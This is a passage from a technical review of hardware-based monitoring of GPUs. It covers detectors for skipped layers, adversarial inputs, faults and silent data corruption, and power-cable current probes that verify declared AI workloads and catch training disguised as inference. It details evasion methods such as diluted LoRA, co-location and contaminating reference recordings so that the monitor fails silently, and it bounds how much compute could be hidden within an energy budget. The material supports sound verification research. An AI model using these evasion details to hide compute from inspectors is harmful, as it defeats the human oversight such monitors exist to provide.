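Almusaddar and colleagues also measured how other programs running on the GPU affect the recordings. When only AlexNet, another image classifier, was running, the recordings had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. The average fell to 0.95 when three more copies of AlexNet were running and to 0.90 alongside a simple program that adds lists of numbers. The researchers describe the method as robust to this interference but acknowledge that the lower scores could cause more false alarms. They do not report detection or false-positive rates under these conditions.

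The software version relies on CUPTI, Nvidia's interface for building profilers. Like other profilers, it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the program, so it suits owners protecting their own work. Almusaddar and colleagues say that profiling measurably slows programs and can distort short kernels, but they do not say by how much.

They therefore designed a hardware version, in which each of the GPU's processor blocks would send its counts straight to a checking circuit on the same chip. They tested it in a simulator set up to resemble the GTX 480, a GPU from 2010. The extra circuits took up about 0.03% of the chip's area and slowed programs by an average of 4.6%, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet. The readings share the chip's internal connections with the program's own data, so programs that move a lot of data, as neural networks do, slow down the most.

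The evidence for the hardware version's accuracy is weaker than for the software version's. In simulation, recordings of attacked programs scored below 0.09 for similarity to normal recordings, and the skipped layers were again obvious. However, the paper gives no scores for pairs of normal runs, so readers cannot estimate the hardware version's false-positive rate.

### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can also make a model fail without changing the program. Adversarial images are altered too slightly for a person to notice, but the changes make a classifier give the wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. The classifier still runs every layer as usual, so ShadowScope's counters would probably look normal.

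*Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes a design called SAMURAI, which has two parts. The first is a new kind of counter, the AI Performance Counter, which would record statistics about the numbers each layer of a model produces, including how many are zero and their average, extremes and spread. The second, TANTO, is a small machine-learning model on the same chip that would use these statistics to classify each input as normal or adversarial. It could then alert the user or stop the computation.

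A small change in an image can affect these statistics because many image classifiers replace negative numbers with zero after each layer. Suppose four units in a layer compute 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.5. The layer passes on 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0, so half of its outputs are zero. If an attacker's change raises the second number from −0.1 to 0.05, only a quarter are zero. SAMURAI also counts the operations in each layer, but in a standard image classifier that number depends on the model and the image size, so it should not help distinguish an altered image from a normal one.

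Rahaman and colleagues tested SAMURAI on adversarial images made with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that will alter the label. They used three older image classifiers and three collections of small images, and tried six types of model as TANTO. Accuracy ranged from 90% to 98%. The best type, a neural network designed for sequences, averaged 97%.

Although the paper focuses on hardware, Rahaman and colleagues collected the statistics with software hooks, which are pieces of code that copy the numbers from inside a running model. The results don't come from a chip or a simulation of one, so the experiment shows that the statistics contain useful information, but not that a chip could collect them with little overhead.

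The results give accuracy without separate detection and false-positive rates. If TANTO made mistakes equally often on normal and adversarial images, 97% accuracy would mean a false-positive rate of 3%. A service that classified a million normal images a day would then have 30,000 false alarms daily.

The choice of attack may also have made detection easier. DeepFool makes the smallest change it can to an image, so the classifier gives the wrong label a score only slightly higher than the right one. TANTO may have learned to detect these close scores. An attacker who changed the image slightly more could widen the gap and remove this clue. Rahaman and colleagues used DeepFool for both training and testing, so their results do not show how well TANTO would detect attacks made with another method or by someone who knew how TANTO worked.

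The paper has no figures for chip area or power, so the hardware overhead is unknown. Classifying one image took between 0.52 and 1.4 seconds, and TANTO added between 0.034 and 0.365 seconds. Rahaman and colleagues give the time overhead as 3.9% to 20.7%, but they divide the extra time by the new total. Relative to the original time, the slowdown is 4% to 26%, and it was largest for the models with the most layers. These figures may still be too low, because the combined times are exactly the sum of the original time and TANTO's, which leaves no time for collecting the statistics.

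### Finding faults without knowing the workload

Unlike attacks, faults are not deliberately hidden, but they can still go unnoticed for a long time if they only slow a machine down. *GUARD*, a paper about large training clusters, explains that standard health checks mainly test whether a GPU works correctly and often miss one that has become slow. Detection is harder for a cloud provider, which cannot look inside its tenants' jobs to see how fast they should be running.

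In *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that a provider can detect anomalies from hardware readings alone. Their system, Reveal, takes about 150 types of reading every 100 ms from a machine's CPUs, GPUs, memory, disks and network connections. This produces more than 700 streams of data per machine, because each CPU core and GPU has its own readings. After studying over 30 AI programs, they dropped streams that closely followed others, which left about 400. Collecting data every 100 ms added 1.2% to 1.4% to the CPU's load.

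Reveal divides the data into three-second windows, with a new window starting every second, and describes each one with statistics such as averages and trends. Three methods then detect unusual windows without labelled examples. The simplest method measures how far the statistics are from their usual values. The second, Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for which readings normally change together. For example, a GPU's power usually rises with its utilisation, so a window with high utilisation and low power would stand out even if neither value was unusual alone. The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random. An unusual window tends to end up by itself after only a few splits.

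Chen and colleagues describe five problems that they found or created:

| Problem | Main signs in the readings | Effect of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| A program's memory was attached to the wrong CPU | the CPU spent longer waiting for data | 6.0% faster |
| Two machines had too few queues for exchanging data | a busy CPU, bursts of network traffic and falling GPU power | 3.1% faster |
| A few CPU cores handled most of the signals from network and storage devices | sudden changes in the load on individual cores | no significant change in speed |
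| One of nine servers had reserved memory that it did not use | higher reported memory use than on the other eight | correct memory readings |
| Chen and colleagues deliberately dropped 0.1% to 1% of network packets | data resent in more concentrated bursts | not applicable |

The first three problems arose during fine-tuning of a DeepSeek language model with 7 billion parameters on two GPU machines. The first fix, attaching the memory to the right CPU, reduced the running time from 1,823 to 1,715 seconds. The measurements varied between runs, and the reported margins of error suggest a true saving of between about 1% and 11%. The evidence for the second fix is weaker, because its true saving could be close to zero.

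Reveal flagged the unusual readings, but people had to find the cause and fix it. More than half of the statistics that made windows stand out on the GPU machines concerned the CPU's clock speed and the signals devices send it. A provider that collected only NVML readings would have lacked this information and might have noticed only that the GPUs were sometimes waiting.

Reveal's accuracy is hard to judge because each of its three methods flags roughly the most unusual 1% of windows in a run, even if the machine is working perfectly. In a half-hour run, that is about 18 windows per method. The same rule makes it difficult to judge a repair by counting alarms. After Chen and colleagues fixed the memory problem, alarms linked to slow memory became rarer, but those linked to uneven CPU load rose from 6.9% to 10.4%.

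The packet-loss experiment is the best test of Reveal because Chen and colleagues knew what the fault was and when it occurred. Reveal flagged network readings at every rate of loss, although average network speed did not change. But ordinary fine-tuning also made the machines resend thousands of packets, and the paper does not report how often Reveal failed to distinguish packet loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

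Like a one-class model, Reveal could classify a fault or a miner as normal if it was there from the start of the run. Comparing machines can help, as it did with the server that had reserved too much memory, but only if most machines are healthy. Chen and colleagues did not test any attacks.

### Silent data corruption

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes faults in which a processor gives a wrong result and the hardware shows no sign of an error. These are more dangerous than faults that only slow a machine down, because a slow machine still produces correct results. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), possible causes include manufacturing defects, ageing and unsuitable voltage settings. Some faulty chips make the same mistake consistently, while others fail only now and then under heavy load.

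If an arithmetic unit multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 7, even error-correcting memory stores the 7. During training, the wrong number can affect the model's weights and every later step.

These errors are rare on any one chip but common in large training runs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that they caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, which describes the AEGIS detection system, reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 16,000 GPUs would have one about every five days. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only the incidents that AEGIS found.

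Such rare events would be hard to detect from hardware telemetry even if they left a trace in it. A detector that checked each GPU every 30 seconds and gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks would still produce more than 2,000 false alarms for each real incident. AEGIS deals with this in two stages. The first looks for possible corruption with little overhead, and the second verifies whether it happened. The system slowed training by 0.86% and identified 13 faulty GPUs.

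Neither Benda and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their readings against silent corruption. Temperature readings might help a provider decide when to run diagnostic tests on a GPU, because *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that the errors can depend on temperature. But a hot GPU may be working perfectly, so its temperature cannot show whether an error has occurred.

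A more direct approach is to examine the training itself. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) introduced artificial errors while training a language model on one GPU. Its detector looks for changes to the model's weights that are likely to make the model suddenly worse or produce invalid numbers. When it finds one, it repeats the most recent training step. This works well for one-time errors, but a chip with a permanent defect might produce the same error again, so it would be safer to repeat the step on a different GPU.

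### Why wrong answers can look normal

These experiments cover problems with very different effects on a chip's work:

| Problem | Effect on the work | Would hardware readings show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | adds a heavy, steady load | usually, unless the miner varies its load or shares the GPU |
| A skipped layer | removes instructions | yes, in detailed activity counters |
| RowHammer | adds memory traffic | only while the attack is under way |
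| Badly placed memory or lost packets | adds waiting time | yes, often in CPU or network readings |
| A manipulated image | changes the numbers | probably only with counters that examine those numbers |
| Altered weights or silent data corruption | changes the numbers | probably not |

The cases in the last two rows are hard to detect because a chip normally does the same work whatever numbers it processes. If an attacker changes one weight in a model from 0.5 to −0.5, the chip still fetches the same number of bytes and performs the same number of multiplications. Similarly, a chatbot does much the same work per word for a cake recipe as for weapon-making instructions.

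The numbers a chip processes slightly affect its power use, because circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1. Altering one weight among billions changes power use far too little to detect, because sensor errors and normal changes in a chatbot's traffic would hide the difference.

A hardware monitor has a good chance of detecting a RowHammer attack while it is happening, because the attack creates heavy memory traffic. Once the bits have flipped, the attacker can stop. The damaged model then gives worse answers but runs at its usual speed, with its usual power use and instruction counts, so a monitor that was switched off during the attack or installed after it would have nothing unusual to detect.

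The owner could find this damage by comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy. Detecting a wrong calculation takes more effort, because someone has to repeat at least part of the work or check the result in another way. Counters like SAMURAI's would avoid the repetition, but they would have to summarise the numbers inside the model, which could reveal something about users' data. That would be a problem for cloud providers that promise their tenants not to look at this data.

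## Experiments with current sensors outside the chip

Most of the GPU detectors described so far depend on readings that an operator's software could replay or fake. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier would not help, because its input would still be false. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) raises the same objection to utilisation counters, on-chip clocks and memory traffic, which all come from chips that the operator controls.

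A verifier could get around this by fitting its own sensor to the cable that powers the GPU. The operator could still change the GPU's work to produce a different current, but could not alter the measurements afterwards. Such a sensor also takes far more measurements, though only of current. In five seconds, Rahman and Tajdari's monitor collected 45 numbers from NVML, five for each of its nine readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor collected about 49 million measurements in the same time.

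### What a probe on the power cable measures

Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, as did Kimpson (2026) in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The coil is a flexible loop of wire that fits around a cable, so installing it doesn't require cutting into the GPU's power supply. When the current in the cable changes, its changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the coil. A small circuit converts this voltage into a signal proportional to the current.

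The coil responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure a steady one. The probe in these experiments works from 34 Hz upwards, so it also cannot directly measure the rise and fall of current during a training job, which repeats about once a second. The researchers recovered this rhythm from faster variations in the GPU's current, which occur thousands of times a second and are generally stronger when the chip is busy. Measuring their average strength over every 2 ms gives a curve, called the envelope, that rises and falls with the chip's workload.

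The probe measures the current in the GPU's auxiliary supply cable but not the current that reaches the card through its PCIe slot. It also does not measure the traffic between GPUs or the voltage, which a verifier would need to calculate power. A verifier therefore cannot use this probe to apply Rahman and Tajdari's argument that training needs more energy than inference. Both studies relied on features that do not depend on the overall size of the signal, such as how its variation is divided between frequencies.

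These gaps also limit how well the probe can check NVML readings. The probe cannot confirm that a GPU drew the 600 W recorded in its log. It could show that the timing of the GPU's work had changed while the log stayed the same, but neither study reports comparing the two.

Other sensors could fill some of the gaps. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes a board that sits between a computer's power supply and its components and can measure the GPU's power consumption separately from that of the CPU and motherboard. Rahman plans to use six consumer GPUs with a Rogowski coil, magnetic and temperature sensors, microphones and a thermal camera, according to *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project page on the research funding site Manifund. The coil is one of the cheaper items, at $150.

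### Recognising training from five seconds of current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo Design, a company that provides GPUs fitted with sensors for security research. They ran 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning (further training of all of a model's weights), LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several batches before each optimizer update. They made ten recordings of each combination and of each of 25 non-AI workloads, for a total of 930.

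Each recording lasted five seconds, at about 10 million measurements a second. The researchers reloaded the model before each recording, which avoided data leakage between windows from the same run.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier computes 30 statistics for each recording, 22 of which describe the frequencies in the current. One random forest classifies the work as AI or not, and another then classifies it as training or not. On models left out of the fitting data, the classifier was 97% accurate. One that labeled every recording "training" would have scored 55%. The test was made slightly easier by the inclusion of three sizes of Qwen3 among the 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp treated them as separate families, so withholding one size could leave the others in the fitting data.

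The optimizer update did most to make training recognisable, because it appears in the current as a brief quiet period that inference lacks.

Nearly all of the variation in the current was below 20 kHz, and the phases of work differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The probe's high speed therefore contributed little to the result. When the researchers reduced the recordings to 38,000 measurements a second, the classifier was still 94.6% accurate.

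A verifier could therefore use much slower equipment, which might also make operators more willing to accept a probe. Researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks, and a slower recording might reveal less. Neither current-probe study tested how much it would reveal.

The classifier's dependence on the optimizer update could become a problem with larger models. Gargiulo and Kulp chose settings that made a full training step fit into five seconds, so every training recording contained at least one complete update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a step time of about 6.2 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A five-second recording of such a run could fall entirely between two updates. A verifier could record for longer, but the experiment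 does not show how well the classifier would recognise training without an update.

The inference recordings were also simpler than commercial service, because each contained a single model running in a continuous loop, with a fixed batch size and sequences of 512 tokens. As with Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, it is therefore unclear how many false alarms a busy chatbot would cause.

### Disguised training

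Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods on each of the 17 models. This table gives the share that each of three versions of the classifier identified as training. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect how much the results varied between models.

| Kind of disguise | Fitted to no disguises | Fitted to the other three disguises | Fitted to all four, tested on new models |
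|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference (diluted LoRA) | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to recognise, as it was for Rahman and Tajdari. LoRA changes few weights, so its optimizer update is very short and causes only a brief quiet period. This hardly affects the classifier's statistics, which are calculated over the whole five seconds.

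The researchers therefore added a rule that looks for a single dip:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20 ms average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope)

The rule changed the classifier's answer from inference to training if a recording met two conditions. First, for the classifier trained on only the other three disguises, the dip depth had to be more than 0.32. If the envelope falls from its usual level of 10 units to 3.2 for 20 ms, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of diluted LoRA. Second, at least half of the variation during the dip had to be below 10 kHz, because an idle GPU is also quiet but has more of its variation at higher frequencies.

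The figure of 98% or more is somewhat optimistic. The classifier had no examples of diluted LoRA, but the rule was designed using such examples, specifically to catch this disguise. It was not designed for new disguises that an operator might use.

The rule also causes some false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that the rule added no false alarms on the recordings they used to choose it. On held-out ordinary recordings, the rule raised the false-positive rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the classifier. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so a 2.5-point increase would mean about 430 more false alarms per GPU each day if the verifier acted on every window.

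Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results for diluted LoRA with the 42.6% that Rahman and Tajdari reported, and suggest that the faster probe makes evasion much harder. That may be true, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Rahman and Tajdari used a white-box disguise, and the studies used different models and windows.

Unlike Rahman and Tajdari's, the study measures how much the disguises slow training. On the four models for which the paper gives figures, disguised training processed 28% to 69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary full fine-tuning, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same number of tokens. This comparison understates the slowdown from diluted LoRA, because undisguised LoRA is much faster than full fine-tuning. The extra GPU-hours would discourage a company more than a government determined to train in secret.

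### Checking declared work against a recording

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including any disguises the verifier can think of. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which inspectors get temporary access to the operator's machines, record how the chips behave during permitted work, and later look for departures from those recordings. They thought identifying workloads from power readings would probably be difficult if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. They considered it more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of the work they would later monitor.

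Kimpson tested this idea on an H200 hosted by the same company and with the same type of probe as Gargiulo and Kulp, at about 200,000 measurements a second. The experiment produced 23.4 hours of recordings from 62 runs. In the test, the operator declared three kinds of work, all of them ordinary for a GPU that serves a chatbot: decode, prefill and idling. The other recordings contained undisguised training, non-AI programs and five classes of disguise:

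- switching between training and inference (time-sharing)
- running them as two simultaneous programs (co-location)
- varying the timing of training steps
- padding the training
- lowering the GPU's power limit

Longer recordings made it possible to test the detector as a continuous monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second traces each contained one kind of work, but in practice an operator might start and stop hidden training during a long period of inference.

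The detector is a one-class model, an isolation forest like the one in Chen and colleagues' fault detector. It gives more unusual five-second windows higher scores. Kimpson calls the recordings of declared work the reference and divides them into two parts. The first, the fit, contains the 680 windows of decode, prefill and idling that the model learns from. The second, the threshold set, contains another 340 windows, half decode and half idling, and is used to set the score at which the monitor flags a window.

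Without training on any disguised workloads, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every class of disguise when it had a complete reference, including every co-location window. However, Kimpson measured these detection rates on recordings used during development, with only one run for each of three mixtures of co-located training and inference. On recordings from a separate day, the false-positive rates were 0.6% for decode and 0.1% for idling.

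### From a score to an alarm

The monitor turns the current into alarms in four steps:

1. It takes a five-second window of current, starting a new window every second, and computes 25 statistics for each one.
2. The one-class model gives the window a score.
3. The monitor flags the window if its score is above the 95th percentile of the scores in the threshold set. In the main experiment, this threshold was 0.629.
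4. An alarm starts when the monitor has flagged three of the last five windows, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

Suppose five consecutive windows had these scores:

| Start of window | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Above 0.629? | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

The alarm would start with the fifth window, the third to exceed the threshold. The flagged window at one second would not have caused an alarm on its own.

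By definition, about 5% of the windows in the threshold set score above the threshold, even though they contain only permitted work. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, at least three of any five would be flagged about 0.12% of the time. The three-in-five rule gives less protection than this calculation suggests, because each window shares four of its five seconds with the next. A disturbance lasting a fraction of a second could appear in five windows in a row and cause an alarm by itself.

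Kimpson ran the monitor on a full day of recordings that included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference by time-sharing. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, close to the two-second minimum needed to accumulate three flagged windows.

In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, probably because the alarm from an earlier episode had not yet ended. Kimpson counted these as detected only if the monitor had flagged few of the windows between episodes. The median delay comes from episodes that started a new alarm. The monitor still detected every episode with alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows in three to five in five, and with thresholds that flagged from 1% to 10% of the threshold set.

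The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. The remaining 28.5 minutes were decode and had no alarms. With so little data, the true alarm rate during decode could, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one a day would take about three days of decode without an alarm. The test day included no declared prefill.

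### Comparison with classifiers

Kimpson also fitted a classifier to labelled examples from the same GPU. It detected all the co-located training and nearly all of the other disguises, although it flagged only 76% of windows in one run with varied timing. It raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of decode. A classifier can therefore do almost as well as the one-class model if the verifier has examples of both the declared work and the training, recorded on the GPU it will monitor.

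Results were less predictable when the examples came from elsewhere. Kimpson refitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and tried them on the new ones. The hardest test was one co-located run in which neither program paused to make room for the other:

| Detector | Detection rate for the hardest co-located run | Declared prefill wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
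| One-class model, same GPU | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier, same GPU | 100% | 4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, no disguises in fitting data | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, disguises in fitting data | 100% | 100% |

Adding examples of disguised training made Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier much better at catching the hidden run, but the classifier then also labeled all of the declared prefill as training. The mistake is plausible because prefill closely resembles the forward pass of training. A verifier that tested the classifier only on disguised training would not have discovered the problem.

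The comparison favours the detectors fitted to the monitored GPU, because both were trained on the prefill recording in the table. The equipment also differed between the studies. Kimpson could not fully reproduce the published accuracy of 97%, and the refitted classifier reached only 91% on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. The slower rate alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Gargiulo and Kulp reported about 95% at a similar rate. Kimpson also used fewer statistics, which may explain some of it.

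### Loud and silent failures

The one-class model depends entirely on its reference recordings. Inspectors might forget to record one kind of declared work, or the operator might secretly run training during the recording. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms during declared work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it stays quiet during declared work but misses hidden training, so it appears to work well.

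| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all 188 episodes detected | one alarm in 8.8 hours | none |
| Decode only, in both parts | all co-located windows flagged | in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | loud |
| Fit has only decode, threshold set also has idling | all 188 episodes missed | no alarms | silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | none of the hardest co-located run flagged | fewer windows flagged | silent |
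| Training makes up 7% of the fit | no full fine-tuning flagged, all LoRA flagged | no rise in flagged windows | silent |

If the inspectors record only decode, the model's training data contains no examples of an idle GPU, so the model gives idling a high score and raises an alarm almost continuously. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspectors can quickly find the cause and record the missing activity.

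Adding idling to the threshold set but not to the fit makes the failure much harder to notice. Idling still gets high scores because the model was not fitted to it. These scores now make up half of the threshold set, which raises the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. At this higher threshold, neither idling nor hidden training causes alarms.

Even a small amount of training in the threshold set has a similar effect. The threshold is the 95th percentile, so the highest 5% of scores lie above it. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work, training made up just over 5% of the total. The threshold therefore rose into the range of training scores, and the monitor missed every window of the hardest co-located run.

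When the data used to fit the model includes training, the model learns to treat training as declared work and gives it low scores. Once full fine-tuning and LoRA together made up 7% of that data, the monitor stopped detecting a separate run of full fine-tuning but still flagged all of a LoRA run. It continued to detect at least part of the hardest co-located run until training made up 60% of the data.

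The monitor had little margin for error even with a complete reference. The lowest window score in the hardest co-located run was 0.658, not far above the threshold of 0.629. A few decode windows scored higher than that. Kimpson estimated that the threshold might range from 0.545 to 0.641 with different recordings of declared work.

### Protecting the reference

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recording and ensure that the operator cannot run training during it. This is hard to do because the recording happens on the operator's own chips. Kimpson compares it to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors who check warheads against a template must first establish that the template came from a genuine warhead. The study used reference recordings that were made honestly, and it did not test a way for inspectors to witness them.

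Baker and colleagues propose recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware instead. The operator could not contaminate that recording, but it would have to match how other chips behave. Neither current-probe study tested this, because each used only one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked well on unfamiliar GPU models, but a one-class model might flag small differences between cards as undeclared work.

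The inspectors should also record on several days. In a small trial, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. With these references, the monitor flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. The main reference, which covered several sessions, was much more stable. With it, the monitor flagged only 5 of 850 windows across five decode runs, and each was the first window of its run.

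Idling varied more from day to day. The monitor flagged 9% of idle windows in the threshold set but only 0.1% of those recorded the day before. Aliasing may have contributed, because the equipment had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to record properly. Aliasing had a negligible effect during training, but on an idle GPU the false fluctuations it produced could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. Idling largely determined the threshold, so a different recording device might have led to a different threshold.

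Inspectors can best protect against silent failures by running a known training job on the monitored GPU and checking that the alarm goes off. The working monitor flagged every window of undisguised training, while the monitor whose data included idling only in the threshold set flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault.

Testing the monitor only on undisguised training can give false confidence. When training made up 5% of the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training but completely missed the hardest co-located run. Inspectors therefore need test runs that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might, even though the one-class model learns without examples of disguised training.

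### What an alarm means on a working system

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the GPU is running an undeclared workload, which may or may not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran non-AI programs. Those programs scored in the same range as training, so a higher score does not make training more likely. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed training steps but discarded the results, and so trained no model.

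An agreement could make this workable by requiring the operator to declare everything, so that any departure would be a breach or a mistake that needed explaining. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator might have installed new software or made an error in the declaration. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier produces a more specific result, but it can misclassify legitimate work missing from the data it was fitted to.

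The number of declarations could become a serious burden. The operator in Kimpson's experiment served one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. A commercial service might run dozens of models, change them often and handle very different requests from hour to hour, and the reference would have to include every kind of work. A wider permitted range would probably also make it easier to hide something within it, although Kimpson did not test this.

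Recording the reference in the experiment took about 1.4 hours of GPU time. If every card in a cluster of 10,000 needed its own reference, recording them all would take about 14,000 GPU-hours, and would have to be repeated whenever the declared work changed substantially. The cards could be recorded at the same time, but each would need a probe. Kimpson did not test whether one probe could monitor several GPUs, or whether the method works when many GPUs train a model together.

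Nobody in Kimpson's experiment adjusted the disguises in response to the detector, whereas Rahman and Tajdari had done so over five rounds. The recordings also did not include diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect in the other two studies. The very high detection rates therefore apply only to five fixed disguises. Scher and Thiergart considered a far more capable opponent, a well-resourced government that could write its own software to imitate permitted work.

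Both studies also assume that the operator cannot tamper with the probe. The operator's software can't alter a sensor that belongs to the verifier, but the sensor is still in the operator's building. Gargiulo and Kulp say it would need protection against tampering and probably inspectors on site at all times. Kimpson and colleagues expect that real agreements will rarely give inspectors access to individual GPUs. They expect the meters to be on whole racks or the building's main supply, where they would take about ten measurements a second.

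## Theory and simulation of what power readings can show

Kimpson's monitor needed a probe on the GPU's own cable. A meter on a building's main supply would be easier to install, but it would record only total power. A verifier might hope to learn from that record how much computation the GPUs did and whether any of it was training. The amount matters because some rules on AI training set a threshold in arithmetic operations. For example, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

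### From energy to operations

Every operation uses some energy, so total energy ought to limit the number of operations. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham work out how tight that limit is when the operator is trying to get around it. They start with an equation for power at time t:

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

Measured power can be written as P = P₀ + rF, where F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each operation uses. P₀ is the overhead, which is the power drawn for everything except computing, such as leakage current and cooling. If r and P₀ were fixed and known, a verifier could calculate the rate of computation from the power reading as F = (P − P₀)/r.

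However, the operator can change r. When the researchers multiplied matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Suppose a meter reads 330 W, of which 80 W is overhead. The other 250 W could power either 114 trillion operations a second at the higher value of r or 227 trillion at the lower one.

Four things affect r:

| What varies | Why it matters | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
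|---|---|---|
| Number format | shorter numbers use less circuitry | 13.5 |
| Data values | circuits use energy when bits switch | 1.88 |
| Location of the data | fetching from distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | energy rises with the square of the voltage | about 1.5 |

The researchers measured the first three using 60 combinations of format, data pattern and location. They could not control the A100's clock, which determines its voltage, so the last figure is an estimate. Data location made little difference because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, but it would probably matter more in decode.

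Changing a single weight barely affects a GPU's power draw, but replacing all of the data has a large effect. The matrices that drew the least power contained only zeros. In those that drew the most, neighbouring numbers had opposite bits (0101 next to 1010), so every input bit flipped at each step. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already found that an A100's power could vary by 67% when the same matrix multiplication used different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the multiplication that drew more power also ran about 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy per operation. That paper also cites a 2024 study by Gregersen and colleagues, which found power differences of nearly 40%.

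### The limits on hidden work

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the verifier has a trustworthy meter and has separately confirmed that the declared work took place. The verifier must still determine how much extra work the operator could have done. Extra work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm if the measured total is higher than the declared work could have used.

The verifier has to allow for the most expensive version of the declared work. An operator who does it more cheaply can spend the difference on hidden work, which gives an energy limit:

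energy limit = h × (r_hi − r_lo) ÷ r_cov + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_cov × C_max)

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

capacity limit = γ × (1 − h)

Both limits are fractions of C_max, the most operations the GPU could do during the observation in the declared number format. The other symbols are:

- h, the declared work as a fraction of C_max
- r_hi and r_lo, the highest and lowest energy per declared operation
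- r_cov, the lowest energy per hidden operation
- ΔE₀, the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy
- γ, the GPU's top speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its top speed in the declared one

The smaller limit is the bound on hidden work. For example, suppose a GPU could do 100 operations during the observation and its operator declares 50, so h is 0.5. A declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 0.5. The GPU does hidden operations twice as fast as declared ones, and the verifier knows the overhead exactly.

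1. The verifier has to accept up to 50 × 1.2 = 60 units of energy.
2. The operator does the declared work for 50 × 0.8 = 40 units, which leaves 20.
3. Those 20 units pay for 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 hidden operations.
4. The declared work takes half of the time. In the other half, the GPU could do 100 hidden operations, so all 40 fit.

The energy limit is 0.4 and the capacity limit is 1.0, so the operator could hide work equal to 0.4 of the GPU's declared-format capacity.

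The operator also chooses how much work to declare. Declaring more work provides more spare energy but leaves less time. In this example, the two limits meet when h is about 0.71, where the operator could hide 0.57. The researchers report the bound at the value of h that helps the operator most.

### Results on an A100

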